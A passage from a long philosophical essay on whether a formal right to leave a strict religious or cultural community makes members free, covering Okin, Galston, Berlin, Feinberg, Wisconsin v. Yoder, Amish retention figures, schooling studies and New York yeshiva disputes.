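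The fisherman example has a similar weakness. It shows that a person can live well without examining his life, which many liberals would accept. According to *Value Pluralism, Autonomy and Toleration*, those who put toleration first hold that a way of life can have value even if the people in it never chose it or reflected on it. But the fisherman knows little about the outside world because he lives far from most of it, not because anyone has hidden it from him. Even if he lives well, it doesn't follow that village elders would be entitled to burn his letters to keep him ignorant.

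It is also doubtful that he would want this protection himself. Galston has argued that some real goods depend on illusions. Weinstock, who wrote *Value Pluralism, Autonomy and Toleration*, replies that this is how things look to a theorist, not to a believer. Religious people care about truth as much as anyone, and they do not shrug at the suggestion that their beliefs are false. They deny it. If the fisherman's religion gives his life meaning because he thinks it is true, he would find it odd to hear that his best interest lies in never finding out otherwise. (He might still want to avoid arguments for other reasons, such as having fish to catch.)

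Norton shares much of Kukathas's tolerance and would let associations discriminate and limit speech among their members. But he thinks leaving has to be a real option, which in a modern Western country means at least that everyone gets an education and can find a livelihood outside. If parents deny a child basic care, he would have the state remove the child, since the child can't leave without help.

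### Okin on girls

A fisherman has a trade he could practise on another coast, but his sister might not. In *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002), Okin argued that women tend to be least able to leave the groups that treat them worst, because girls in those groups often get less schooling than boys, marry early and sometimes against their will, and are brought up to be subordinate.

The same formal right to leave can be worth much less to one member than to another when several disadvantages add up. A brother and sister in a strict community might both have the right to leave at eighteen, but he has had ten years of school and can lay bricks, while she left school at twelve, married at sixteen and has a baby. If both come to hate the community at twenty, he can look for work in the next town. She would have to support herself and the baby without a trade, if her husband's family let her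 take the child at all. She is also less likely to come to hate the community, because she has learned since childhood that a good woman accepts her place.

It also gives her less influence if she stays. Suppose the community treats 50 men and 50 women badly, and 20 of the men but only 1 of the women would leave over it. Leaders who want to keep their members but can satisfy only one group will improve things for the men. An exit right that only some members can use may therefore direct better treatment away from those who need it most. Okin had similarly argued that the spouse who could more easily manage alone has more power in a marriage.

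Okin also thought leaving was a poor remedy even for women who could manage it. A woman may love her religion and her relatives and object only to her own position among them. If she must either put up with the rules or lose everyone she knows, outsiders don't help her much by protecting her right to leave.

Okin had raised part of this in a 1998 article. In *Feminism, Multiculturalism, Oppression, and the State*, Spinner-Halev (2001) argued that the article exaggerates the danger for one group she discusses, the daughters of immigrants. Okin and Spinner-Halev both relied on Laurie Olsen's study of a California high school, where young immigrant women faced arranged marriages, heavy domestic duties and rules that did not bind their brothers. Spinner-Halev notes that nearly all of them also said they would be more lenient with their own daughters. He takes this as a sign that a liberal society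 can quickly change people's expectations, even when parents resist.

His explanation doesn't apply to closed communities. He thinks immigrant families change because they have few institutions of their own to shield them from the society around them. He considers conservative religious groups with their own schools, camps and social life a much greater threat to their daughters' autonomy. A community that keeps its girls from meeting outsiders removes the influence he relies on to answer Okin.

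### Galston's conditions and what they leave out

Galston, like Kukathas, puts toleration ahead of autonomy, but he does not think a formal right to exit is enough. He argues that members must also be able to judge other ways of life and take part in them, and must be free from brainwashing and other non-physical coercion.

These conditions address some of Okin's causes better than others. Decent schooling would do much to meet the requirements of knowledge, judgment and fitness for life outside, but early marriage is harder to address. A woman of twenty with three children might know all about the next town, be able to judge it and have a job waiting there, and still be unable to leave because her husband's family would keep the children. She has a meaningful exit right on Galston's list only if we don't count that threat as coercion.

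Being raised for subordination is a harder case still. "Brainwashing" suggests a cult that breaks down an adult's personality in a few weeks, and Leah's parents and teachers did nothing so dramatic. If her upbringing counts as brainwashing, many ordinary religious childhoods might too, and Galston would have to ask for far more interference than a defender of toleration is likely to want. If it doesn't, she could meet all his conditions without ever having wished to leave.

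As an adult, Leah has a realistic exit because she knows about the town, has money, and has a cousin there. Galston's list shows that a realistic exit can be worth having even if it doesn't establish whether her wish to stay is her own.

### Whose conscience does the exit right protect?

Baccarini and Perhat accept that conscience deserves strong protection, but argue that Kukathas fails to protect it. They change the story of Fatima to that of Meliha, who lives in a closed community where she decides what to cook and when to clean, but must follow her husband and tradition in everything else. She thinks this is unjust. Nobody would stop her from leaving, but she has no idea that she could live differently anywhere. She lives against her conscience every day, which is what the exit right was supposed to prevent.

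In a second version, Meliha knows about other communities and wants to join one. But the journey would probably kill her, and if she survived it, she would have none of the skills she needed. Baccarini and Perhat accept that every choice has drawbacks. They object that all of Meliha's prospects outside are miserable and that her community's own policies made them so.

Meliha wants a different life, so we can't learn about contented members from her case. To address those members, Baccarini and Perhat introduce Meghan, a judge who convicts a defendant according to her best judgment, unaware that an intelligence agency has hidden relevant evidence from her. Nobody has forced her to do anything she disapproves of, and she may be satisfied with her verdict. But Baccarini and Perhat think the verdict followed the conscience of the agents who manipulated her rather than her own.

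Meghan's case is more damaging to Kukathas than Meliha's, because he cannot answer it by pointing out that Meghan has no complaint. It also fits some members better than others. Miriam stays in Barrow because its leaders told her that outsiders would kill her, so her case is very like Meghan's. Esther's elders in Denby told her no lies but kept out every book about life elsewhere, which is close to hiding evidence. The fisherman is different, because nobody has kept anything from him. Leah now has the facts, but Barrow raised her to hold a belief about what decent people do. Her case is like Meghan's only if teaching a child one moral view amounts to hiding the others.

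In reply to complaints like Meliha's, Kukathas argues that the majority in a community may also be following their consciences when they try to preserve the group and discourage people from leaving it. He says that to honour freedom of conscience, one must let people reject it as a value. Baccarini and Perhat answer that the majority are then claiming a right to decide how other people live by their own consciences. They also ask why he rules out only force. If conscience entitles elders to keep a girl from learning what she would need to leave, it is not obvious why it doesn't also entitle them to keep her there by force.

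They make the same point with one of Kukathas's own examples. Kukathas uses Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the sirens and still get home, to show that a person may follow conscience by giving up some autonomy. But Odysseus also blocked his crew's ears without asking them, and some of them might have thought the song worth dying for. Parents who keep a daughter from school are restricting someone else, as Odysseus did with his crew, rather than themselves.

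Baccarini and Perhat's demands are fairly modest. Members should have honest information about their own situation and the alternatives, the ability to judge both, and a decent life open to them in at least one other place. The state would help people acquire these abilities but would not make anyone use them. A woman who had them would be entitled to live like Fatima if she still chose to.

Baccarini and Perhat argue that some things, such as hunger, physical pain and imprisonment, are bad everywhere, even if ideas of a decent life differ between cultures. They borrow an example from the philosopher Brian Barry about critics who regretted that the end of smallpox in India had left the goddess Sittala Devi without a purpose. Her worshippers had valued her because they thought she protected them from the disease, so they evidently preferred health to sickness.

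Baccarini and Perhat's proposal limits some people's freedom of conscience. Elders who believe that girls should not learn about other ways of life will have to put up with schools that teach girls about them. The two acknowledge this, and say that the aim should be a fair share of freedom of conscience for everyone, because not everyone can have it in full.

### Who may make exit realistic?

If a formal right to leave isn't enough, someone has to provide whatever else members need. The philosopher Michael Otsuka would leave this to the communities. In his version of the archipelago, even a religious dictatorship may govern itself, but it must educate its children to make free, rational and informed choices and equip them to leave without endangering their welfare. Otsuka admits that this education might threaten the survival of some communities. Baccarini and Perhat conclude that the leaders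 of such communities will not provide it for long, since they feel bound by conscience to preserve the community. If a central state then intervenes, the archipelago will be hard to distinguish from an ordinary liberal state that lets people live by strict rules.

Spinner-Halev worries about cases where that state is an oppressor. He calls a group oppressed if its members suffer violations of basic rights, severely reduced economic opportunities or considerable discrimination by public and economic institutions. His examples include Muslims in India and Israel and Native Americans. If Israel's mostly Jewish legislature rewrote the family law of the country's Muslims, it would be imposing reform on an oppressed group, which it would not be doing if it reduced the power of Jewish religious leaders over marriage and divorce. He argues that avoiding the injustice of imposing reform on an oppressed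 group is often more important than avoiding the injustice of discrimination against women within it, and that imposed reform often harms the people it is meant to help.

This is a serious objection to reforming a group's laws from outside, but it does not show that formal exit is enough. Spinner-Halev himself says that Native American women keep a thin but important level of autonomy because they can leave their communities, so his defence depends on how able they are to leave. Kukathas's picture of open sea between islands also leaves out the fact that a woman who leaves an oppressed group may enter a society that will not hire her or rent her a flat because of where she came from. Outsiders then create part of the difficulty of leaving, and they could reduce it without telling her community how to live.

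Kukathas returned to the subject in *Exit, freedom and gender* (2013), a chapter in a book on exit rights in multicultural societies. His theory lets him accept everything Okin says about girls and still ask who should have the power to act on it. States have often made things worse by intervening in minority communities, and a state strong enough to correct every unfair upbringing could also impose an unfair upbringing of its own. Norton thinks this record is a reason to be cautious about intervening, but not to rule it out.

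Even if the reply succeeds, it shows at most that a state would be unwise to meddle with Fatima's village. Kukathas also claims that she is free. One could accept that officials would only make her situation worse and still believe that she lacks an important freedom.

He also needs the state, or something like it, to enforce formal exit. To find out whether a community is holding a woman by force, officials must be able to reach her and ask. If he trusts them to do that, it is hard to see why he shouldn't also trust them to give her the address of a shelter. Letting them run her children's school would require much more trust.

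### An option nobody wants

So far, both sides have mostly assumed that being able to leave is good for a person. That is less obvious if she will never want to leave. A man who hates fish gains little when a restaurant adds fish to its menu, and one might think Leah gains as little from a right to leave Barrow.

Isaiah Berlin gave the classic reason for resisting this thought in the introduction to his *Four Essays on Liberty* (1969). He discusses Epictetus, the Stoic philosopher and slave who claimed to be freer than his master because he had stopped wanting what he could not have. Berlin accepts that someone like this may be content, but denies that learning to want less has made him free. He compares freedom to a number of doors, and says that how free a person is depends on which doors are open to her, how far they are open and where they lead, whether or not she wants to go through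 them.

On this view, unlocking the gates of Barrow makes Leah freer even if she never goes near them. Berlin's comparison of possibilities to doors also counts against Kukathas, because a door can be partly open. In a note to his lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), Berlin wrote that a person's freedom depends partly on how easy or difficult each possibility is to realise. Someone who would have to risk starvation to leave has little freedom to do so.

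Measuring freedom by counting options also has problems. A choice between fifty brands of soap doesn't seem to make a person freer than a choice between two careers. Economists who try to rank sets of options by how much freedom they offer have therefore often followed Sen in taking people's preferences into account. But such rankings may again count contented slaves as free. Costella (2023) tries to solve this problem in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*.

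Her example is Bob, who would rather be a doctor than a farmer. A new government bans all medical education, and Bob adapts until he prefers farming. To compare his freedom before and after, she uses a rule from the economists Puppe and Xu. Take all the options in either of two sets, A and B, and let E be the ones that count towards freedom. Then A offers at least as much freedom as B if it contains at least as many of them:

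|E ∩ A| ≥ |E ∩ B|

Whether the ban reduces Bob's freedom depends on which options count. If only his favourite counts, the ban reduces his freedom while he still prefers medicine. Once he prefers farming, his favourite is available with or without the ban, so the ban seems not to reduce his freedom at all.

Costella instead counts an option if being able to reject it helps a person express who she is, an idea she takes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. The person must be able to compare the option with her favourite, she must not be indifferent between the two, and the option must not be worse by every standard she cares about. Being beaten to death fails the last condition for Bob because nothing he cares about gives him a reason to choose it. Medicine meets that condition even after he has adapted. He now gives more weight to the reasons for farming, but he still cares about some reason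 for medicine, such as healing the sick.

| How many of the available options count? | Medicine and farming both open | Only farming open |
|---|---|---|
| Only his favourite counts, and he prefers medicine | 1 | 0 |
| Only his favourite counts, and he now prefers farming | 1 | 1 |
| Costella's test, and he prefers medicine | 2 | 1 |
| Costella's test, and he now prefers farming | 2 | 1 |

On her test, the ban makes Bob less free whether or not he has adapted to it. The same reasoning applies to Daniel, who lost his wish to leave while the gates were locked and would now rather stay with his workshop and his friends. If he still misses the sea, at least one thing he cares about favours leaving, so opening the gates gives him an option that counts towards his freedom. By staying, he can now express how much his friends matter to him, which he could not do when he had no alternative.

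This argument may not apply to Leah. Suppose her faith, her love for her sister and her idea of a decent woman all give her reason to stay, and nothing she cares about gives her reason to go. Leaving then fails Costella's third condition. Costella calls this higher-order adaptation, in which society has shaped the concerns by which a person judges her options. Her example is a woman in a conservative society who thinks a miniskirt worse than a long dress in every respect. Costella says such an option may still add to the woman's freedom, but not to her ability to express herself. She treats higher-order adaptation as a separate problem from Bob's.

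So under a ranking based on self-expression, the exit right counts least where a community has shaped its members most thoroughly. Berlin avoids this defect because he counts the options open to Leah regardless of what she cares about. His view seems better for deciding whether the right makes her freer, while Costella's seems better for explaining what else it can do for someone like Daniel.

Few people are likely to be as single-minded as this version of Leah. If she enjoys nursing sick neighbours and has heard that the hospital in town trains nurses, one of her concerns already gives her a reason to leave, though it may never outweigh the rest. An option that someone doesn't want can also matter because other people want it. Costella imagines Chris, who finds steak worse than tofu noodles in every way he cares about. In a society of meat-eaters, having steak on the menu still lets him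 make a statement by refusing it. If some of Leah's friends have left Barrow, her staying may likewise express a loyalty that it could not if nobody ever left.

The right also protects members whose circumstances or beliefs later change. Leah is content at thirty, but when she is forty her husband might start to beat her, or she might lose her faith. If the elders may not use force to keep her, she won't need their permission to leave if she changes her mind. She benefits from that protection now, even if she never uses it.

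Freedom from force doesn't turn a member's staying into consent. Berlin's slave has no frustrated wishes, but he isn't free, because his master won't let him leave. The slaves Nozick imagined are freer in that they may leave whenever they like. But they would stay however badly their master treated them, so their staying is no proof that they accept the treatment.

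## Upbringing of members born into the community

An adult who joins a strict church has lived another way and decided against it, which is some evidence that she accepts the church's rules. A member born into the church never made that decision, and her parents and teachers taught her the standards she will use to judge the community, so they could influence her judgment before she made it. Whether she later stays voluntarily depends a great deal on how she was raised.

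### Rights in trust

In a 1980 paper, *The Child's Right to an Open Future*, the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg proposed an account of what adults owe a child born into such a community. Children and adults share some rights, such as the right not to be assaulted. Other rights, such as the right to practise a religion of one's choice, belong only to adults who can govern their own lives. But Feinberg thought children already hold these adult rights in a special form, which he called rights in trust. Darby (2013), in *The child's right to an open future*, explains that a child cannot yet exercise such a right but will be able to when she is mature. Other people can violate it in the meantime. In Feinberg's example, anyone who cut off the legs of a baby too young to walk would violate her right to walk down the street.

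An exit right seems to be one that adults can violate before a child is old enough to use it. A girl of six can't leave her community, nor should she be able to. But if her elders make sure that she can't read a bus timetable at eighteen, they have already defeated part of the right's purpose. Feinberg thought that education should prepare a child for whichever life turns out to suit her, and that an education that fits her for only one life permanently closes off the others.

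Parents reply that they have rights too. Somebody has to decide how a child grows up, and for many believers, raising children in the faith is part of practising it. Communities add that if a group is not allowed to shape its children, it will die out and its way of life will be closed to everyone. However, *The Rights and Duties of Childrearing* (2003) argues that parents have significantly fewer rights over their children than people generally think, and that they must exercise those rights in the child's interest. The United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child makes a child's best interests a primary consideration, although the United States has not ratified it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights* notes. This standard settles few disputes between a state and devout parents, because parents who believe that their daughter's salvation is at stake think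 that they are serving her best interests, and that a few extra career options are trivial by comparison.

The philosopher Claudia Mills raised a different objection to Feinberg in 2003, that no upbringing keeps every future open. A girl who practises the violin for four hours a day can't also become a gymnast, and a girl whose parents let her try a little of everything may never become good at anything. *Feinberg, Mills and the Child’s Right to an Open Future* reports that philosophers who apply Feinberg's right to genetic selection have also not agreed on what would violate it.

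A rule that parents should leave open as many futures as they can would be hard to apply, because nobody has a good way of counting futures. If we decide which futures matter by asking what children need or deserve, we are relying on that judgment, and the right to an open future adds little to it.

A strict upbringing can add options as well as remove them, so it is hard to judge how open an upbringing is by counting the lives it makes possible. An Amish upbringing may leave a child fewer possible lives than an ordinary one, but some of them are lives that an ordinary upbringing rarely leads to. Hardly anyone who grows up with cars and television becomes Amish. Two demographers, Cory Anderson and Stephanie Thiehoff, searched for adult converts across most of a century and found 154, excluding converts from closely related churches and from Latin America, according to Amish America's *Study: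 Only 154 People Have Joined the Amish in Nearly a Century*. Most outsiders don't want to join, and the Amish do not recruit. Even so, Amish parents can fairly say that they give their children a future that almost no other parents can offer.

A weaker version of Feinberg's idea withstands these objections. Parents need not maximise anything, but they must not both prepare a child for only one life and keep her from learning that there are others. Many religious upbringings would pass that test, but Barrow's and Denby's would not.

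### Two years of high school

The U.S. Supreme Court considered a dispute of this kind in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). The Amish are a Christian group who live mostly in rural areas, reject cars and much other technology, and think that salvation requires living apart from the world. Three Amish fathers in Green County, Wisconsin, refused to send Frieda Yoder and Barbara Miller, both 15, and Vernon Yutzy, 14, to high school after they finished eighth grade at a public school. State law required children to attend school until they were 16, and a county court fined each father $5.

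The dispute was about one or two years of schooling. The Amish accepted the first eight grades because their children had to be able to read the Bible, run a farm and deal with outsiders. They objected to high school because they thought it taught competition and worldly success. It would also take teenagers away from the community when they were supposed to learn its work and grow in its faith. Their lawyer had proposed a compromise used in Pennsylvania, where Amish teenagers attended an Amish vocational school for three hours a week, but the state superintendent rejected it.

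In Wisconsin v. Yoder (1972), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution's protection of religious freedom prevented Wisconsin from making Amish parents send their children to high school until age 16. Chief Justice Burger relied heavily on John Hostetler, a scholar of Amish society, who testified that compulsory high school could eventually destroy the Amish church community. Wisconsin argued that some of the children would leave the Amish and would then need the education. Burger called this "highly speculative" because he saw no specific evidence that the Amish were losing members, and no sign that hard-working people with farm skills would become burdens on society if they left.

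Burger's colleagues had seen evidence that members leave. Justice White, who agreed with the result, pointed to testimony that many children left the faith when they came of age. Justice Douglas cited a Pennsylvania church where 30% had left, and reports of up to 50% elsewhere. Burger also asked whether those who left would burden society, which matters more to taxpayers than to the children. A woman who leaves at twenty and supports herself by cleaning houses for the rest of her life is no burden to anyone, but she may have wanted to be a doctor.

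Wisconsin also argued that the exemption might keep children from making an intelligent choice between Amish life and the outside world. Burger answered that one could say the same of every church school, and that a state that added two years of compulsory high school would itself largely shape the children's religious future. He had a point, since high school teaching isn't neutral about how to live. But the pupils would still have gone home to Amish families every afternoon, so high school would have added a second influence to the mainly Amish one they had under the exemption.

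White thought the case was close. He wrote that some Amish children might want to become nuclear physicists or ballet dancers, and that a state may legitimately try to give them an option besides the life they have led. He voted for the parents because the children already had eight years of school, and said the case would be very different if their religion forbade school altogether.

Douglas dissented in part because nobody had asked two of the children for their views. He thought a court should hear from a child mature enough to have her own view before exempting her parents. Frieda had testified that she left school because of her religion, so he agreed with the Court about her father. He wanted new hearings for Barbara and Vernon, who had not testified. He thought it would not be hard to ask every school-age Amish child in Wisconsin, since a 1968 survey had counted only 256.

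Douglas's proposal would help a child who wants to go to high school but whose parents refuse, a case the majority left open. It does less for a child whose upbringing has taught her not to want to go. Frieda's testimony may have been sincere, but she gave it after fifteen years of an upbringing meant to produce that answer. Douglas worried that a child whose education ended early might have her whole life stunted, and that concern applied to Frieda as much as to Barbara.

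*A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future* (Bandman, 2001) treats *Yoder* as a test case for Feinberg's right. On Feinberg's view, Frieda Yoder's agreement at 15 to leave school shouldn't settle the matter, because adults were holding the right for her until she grew up. But a state that acted on this view would send a fifteen-year-old to school against her own religious convictions as well as her father's.

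### Running around

The Amish can answer the charge that they leave their young no choice by pointing out that nobody is born a member of the church. They baptise people in late adolescence or after, and only baptism commits a person to the church's rules. Rumspringa, which means "running around", starts at 16, before baptism. Amish America's *Rumspringa & Amish Youth (Myths & Realities)* warns that books and films about it vary in accuracy.

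Mazie (2005), in *Consenting Adults?*, describes rumspringa as a year or more in which the church releases young people from its rules. They may try cars, electricity, alcohol and rock and roll before they commit themselves. He points out that this complicates the common image of the Amish as a model illiberal group. If the choice is meaningful, every baptised member has consented as an adult to the rules she lives under, and few liberal parents ask their children for anything similar.

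There are good arguments for rumspringa, the period of Amish adolescence before baptism. A girl in rumspringa knows that other ways of life exist and that some people choose them, and she can ask about them without disgracing herself. Leaving is also easiest at this point. Amish churches commonly shun people who leave after baptism, but someone who was never baptised has broken no vow and can usually go on seeing her family.

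How much an Amish teenager learns about outside life before deciding whether to join the church depends on what she gets to try. Driving a car at seventeen and drinking beer in a field with other Amish teenagers teaches her little about working in a hospital, studying, or being married to someone who isn't Amish. She may also learn the wrong lesson, because a year of parties can make the outside world look like a place for misbehaviour and the church look like the only serious way to live. And because she left school after the eighth grade, she can only sample outside life as a person with no high-school education. If she finds that life unappealing, she may be judging the jobs open to her rather than the wider society.

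Elster's test for a preference that had merely adapted was to send the farm labourer back to the country and see what he then preferred. Rumspringa could work as such a test for some young Amish people. Someone who spends two years working in a town and living among people who aren't Amish has made much the same comparison as Tom, who came back to Barrow after three years in the city. A young person who sleeps at home throughout and sees only Amish friends has hardly made that comparison.

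The Amish could give young people a better choice about baptism without making the outside world attractive. A young person would need enough schooling to try an ordinary job or course, some time among outsiders on ordinary weekdays, and a chance to meet people who left and are doing well. She would also need to know that her parents would still welcome her if she refused, and that she could put off baptism for a few years without losing her place in the community. Some Amish families may already offer most of this, but *Yoder* allows them to withhold the schooling.

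### Why 85% join

On average, 85% or more of Amish children join the church as young adults, according to Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026*. The profile estimates that 421,200 Amish adults and children lived in North America in June 2026. The college's researchers compile the population estimate from almanacs, newspapers, settlement directories and local informants, but they don't give a method for the retention rate.

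Anderson arrived at a similar figure from better-documented data, telling Penn State that about 85% of people born Amish remain and that even fewer seem to have left in recent years. He and Thiehoff built a database of 263,158 people from 71 church directories, which covered an estimated 90% of the Amish in North America. The directories came out between 2009 and 2020, and the study mainly covers 2002 to 2011, so it is weak evidence about teenagers today. The database omits communities that publish no directory.

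Outsiders can't easily check the figure. *Amish fertility in the United States* (Stone, Anderson and Thiehoff, 2025) compared the database's birth rates with those in a large government survey. It identified likely Amish respondents by combinations of speaking Pennsylvania Dutch, having no telephone and farming. The comparison can't do much to check retention, because a woman who leaves, buys a phone and takes a job in town may no longer fit those criteria.

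The two figures may also measure slightly different things, because a man who is baptised at 20 and leaves at 30 has joined but not remained. Elizabethtown College's *Population Growth* mentions that a few members leave after baptism and that rates vary between communities.

Some people see the high figure as proof of contentment. Erraticus' *How to Keep Jews Jewish by Being More Like the Amish* (2016) attributes it to free choice, because people are happier with lives they have chosen. It also quotes a book about rumspringa to the effect that no bond to a faith is firmer than a freely chosen one. This could well be true of many Amish, but the figure would also be high if many young people joined because they could not imagine or manage anything else.

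Let *s* be the share of young people who would join even if they knew other ways of life well and could make a living outside. Let *b* be the share of the others who join anyway, because they lack that knowledge or ability. The share who join is then

*r* = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *b*

and very different communities can produce the same result:

| Would join with good alternatives (*s*) | Share of the others who join anyway (*b*) | Join (*r*) |
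|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0% | 85% |
| 60% | 62.5% | 85% |
| 25% | 80% | 85% |

In the first row, everyone who joins would still have joined if they had good alternatives, while in the last row, 60 of every 85 who join would not have. Measuring *r* more precisely would not help us tell these communities apart.

The American Spectator's *Amish Population Surpasses 400,000* reports that retention has risen over the past 100 years, citing Steven Nolt, who directs the centre at Elizabethtown that studies the Amish. This trend doesn't settle the question either. Amish life may have become more attractive compared with life outside, but leaving may also have become harder. Until 1933, an eighth-grade education met Wisconsin's requirements, so an Amish man who left had about as much schooling as the state required of anyone. Today he would be competing for work with people who finished high school.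 The Amish have also set up their own elementary schools wherever possible, so fewer of their children go to school with outsiders.

Anderson mentions that even people who leave tend to stay close to Amish populations. They may be fond of their families, or may only know how to make a living among people like those they grew up with.

### When the law changes what children learn

To tell whether people raised in a community join it because they are content or because they lack alternatives, we would have to change what they know or can do as children and see whether they still join. Nobody can run that experiment on the Amish, but some governments have changed what children in general must learn, and economists have compared people just young enough to be affected with people slightly too old.

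In *The effect of education on religion* (2014), Daniel Hungerman studied how schooling affected religious affiliation in Canada. Provinces raised their school-leaving ages at different times, so people of similar age had to stay in school for different lengths of time depending on where they grew up. This makes it less likely that the children who got more schooling were already less religious. Hungerman found that an additional year of schooling made people about 4 percentage points less likely to identify with any religion later in life.

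Hungerman's estimate comes from Canadians, and there is no good reason to expect the same effect among the Amish. Applied to them, it would mean that the two years of schooling at issue in *Yoder* cut the share who join from 85% to about 77%. But most Canadians could stop going to church without losing their families or their work, and Hungerman measured whether people called themselves religious, not whether they left a community. The effect on the Amish might be smaller because they lose more by leaving, or it might be larger because their children have less contact with outsiders to begin with.

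In 1997, Turkey raised compulsory secular schooling from five years to eight. In *Education, religion, and voter preference in a Muslim country* (2018), Resul Cesur and Naci Mocan found that the additional schooling made women less likely to describe themselves as religious and less likely to wear a head covering. They found no statistically significant effect on how religious men were. These results fit Okin's view that girls in traditional groups often start with fewer alternatives than boys, although the study doesn't show that this explains them.

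Results like these are hard to interpret because two different explanations predict that belonging falls. More schooling may have let people act on doubts they would have had anyway, or it may have given them the doubts, through secular teachers and less religious friends. Burger would say that the state had used its schools to shape their religious future.

West German states used to require religious education, but at different times they began letting pupils take ethics instead. These reforms provide limited evidence about the effect of teaching itself, because they changed what pupils learned rather than how long they stayed in school. *Can Schools Change Religious Attitudes?* (Benjamin Arold, Ludger Woessmann and Larissa Zierow, 2022) found that pupils affected by the change were less religious as adults and less likely to pray, go to church or belong to one. So some of the religious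 belonging among older Germans seems to have come from compulsory lessons. These were a few hours a week in ordinary schools, and a community that controls all of a child's teaching could presumably have a larger effect.

The older Germans' faith may still have been their own, just as a man's love of Bach can be his own even if it came from compulsory music lessons. But this is a reason not to treat a high rate of belonging as evidence that people compared the alternatives and liked this one best.

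### Hasidic schools in New York

Wisconsin's dispute with the Amish was about schooling after the eighth grade, while the dispute over Hasidic schools in New York is about whether some children learn the basics at all. Many sons of Hasidic Jews, who belong to strictly observant movements, attend yeshivas, religious schools that devote most of the day to Jewish texts. A state law more than 130 years old requires private schools to provide an education "substantially equivalent" to that of public schools. In 2023, after an eight-year investigation, the state said that 18 of the 27 Hasidic schools it had examined did not teach enough English, maths, science and social studies, according to JNS's *NYC must say publicly how it decides if yeshivahs are complying*.

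Defenders of the yeshivas think critics misrepresent the schools. The Jewish Press (2026), a newspaper that has fought the authorities over this for years, points to official exam results in which several Brooklyn yeshivas averaged in the high 80s and 90s in English, while public schools averaged 58.4. The newspaper concedes that these results may not reflect every yeshiva. A school that teaches little English is unlikely to enter its pupils for an English exam, so the scores are good evidence that some yeshivas teach secular subjects very well, but weak evidence about the 18.

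The duty to provide an equivalent education still applied in New York in late 2026, but the state had few ways to enforce it in the near term. In June 2025, the state's highest court ruled that state regulations do not authorise officials to close a school that falls short or require parents to withdraw their children. Parents must decide for themselves how to comply with the law. A law passed in May 2025 had delayed the deadline for yeshivas to comply by more than seven years and let schools design their own exams and choose their accreditors.

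A court in Albany later ruled that yeshivas the state had already found deficient could also use the new options, and would count as compliant as soon as they chose to use them. *PEARLS & Torah Umesorah Move to Dismiss Lawsuit Targeting Yeshiva Education*, a Yeshiva World article that openly takes the yeshivas' side, reports this ruling. It also reports that Michael Rebell, a Columbia professor, sued to have the 2025 law struck down, and that two groups that defend yeshivas asked the court to dismiss the suit.

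On 12 November 2026, an appeals court ordered New York City to release records of how it judges whether private schools comply. The Jewish Press had requested them in 2020, partly to learn what officials thought *Yoder* implied for yeshivas.

*Yoder* probably gives the weakest yeshivas less support than their defenders hope. The Amish children had finished eight grades, and Hostetler had found that Amish eighth-graders did about as well as others in basic skills. Three of the seven justices stressed that the children already had the basic tools of literacy. A boy who reaches 18 with little English or arithmetic lacks the skills those justices relied on. The Court also expected Amish teenagers' farm training to be useful if they left. Years of Talmud study may train the mind very well, but they seem less likely to help a young man find a job.

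### How much ignorance, fear, missing skills and early vows matter

A lack of skills does most to undermine the exit right in practice, but it gives less reason to doubt that a member wants to stay. Someone who can't earn a living outside may still want to leave, and may say so. Her lack of skills casts doubt on her wish to stay mainly if she stopped wanting to leave because she couldn't manage it. Members can also acquire skills as adults. Ben-Porath thinks policy should focus on adults rather than children, partly by providing paths into the wider society. This is most promising for someone who already wants to leave and needs English lessons and a job.

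Ignorance of other ways of life is a more basic problem, because someone like Esther in Denby can't prefer her life to others she has never heard of. But when ignorance is the only obstacle, it is fairly easy to cure. If Esther finds a book about life elsewhere and reads it with interest, she can start comparing that life with her own.

A child who learns that outsiders murder people like her, or that merely wondering about another life makes her wicked, can grow up avoiding the people and thoughts that could correct her, so both her fear and her ignorance persist. Even a woman who knows the next town well gains little from that knowledge if she feels ashamed whenever she thinks of living there. Fear therefore seems to be the strongest reason to doubt that a later wish to stay is free. This is an inference from how fear works, because none of the schooling studies separates its effects from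 those of ignorance.

Many religious parents believe that leaving the faith endangers the soul, and no liberal state could forbid them to teach this. But teaching a child that leaving is a grave mistake is different from teaching her that she must not ask about it. The Amish largely avoid forbidding such questions when they allow their teenagers rumspringa, a period of greater freedom that begins at about sixteen, though they still teach that leaving is a grave mistake.

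Early binding commitments fix a person's existing wishes more than they create a wish to stay. How much harm they do depends on what she knew and feared when she made them. An Amish woman baptised at 21, after a few years of working among outsiders, has made an informed choice, and her vow is good evidence of what she wanted. A girl who marries at 16 is also bound, but she knows only what her parents told her. If she learns more at 25, she will have children to think of, and she may then want to stay more because of them than because of anything she believed when she married.

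## Isolation and group pressure on adult members

Someone who joins a strict community at 25 brings friends, a trade and a memory of having decided things for herself. Leaders who want her never to think of leaving have to undo all of that, while a child's teachers have much less to undo. Many people believe some groups can do this within weeks and without force. They usually call it brainwashing, an idea sociologists of religion have argued about for decades.

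The word "brainwashing" caught on during the Korean War, when Americans feared that Chinese captors could rewrite prisoners' beliefs. According to *Contextualizing Debates About Brainwashing* (2020), academic psychologists and psychiatrists were still willing to be publicly associated with research on brainwashing in the early 1950s, and many of them studied prisoners of war. What happened in the camps was less frightening than the word suggests. Captors who controlled their prisoners' food, sleep and contact with others got many of them to sign propaganda statements, but only 21 of the several thousand Americans who survived refused to go home.

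Later, worried parents applied the word to new religions. Scholars who call these groups "new religious movements" tend to be well disposed towards them, while more critical scholars tend to call them cults.

### What it would take to get her to leave

The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki tried to keep the concept of brainwashing useful despite this dispute. In *Exit Cost Analysis* (1998), he treated it as one of several things that can make a group hard to leave. He wanted to explain why people feel trapped in a group that they are formally free to leave. Because his question was about existing members, he could accept that hardly any recruits are brainwashed into joining.

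Zablocki used "exit cost" to mean whatever it would take to get a person to leave, not just the loss of property or family. If a member would have left for $10,000 last year and would now want $100,000, her exit cost has risen tenfold, even if she owns nothing and has no relatives in the group. Fear of damnation and grief at losing friends both count. A clearer name for this is the felt cost of leaving. Zablocki did not claim that brainwashing replaces a true self with a false one, so a high felt cost alone does not show that a member's wish to stay isn't her own.

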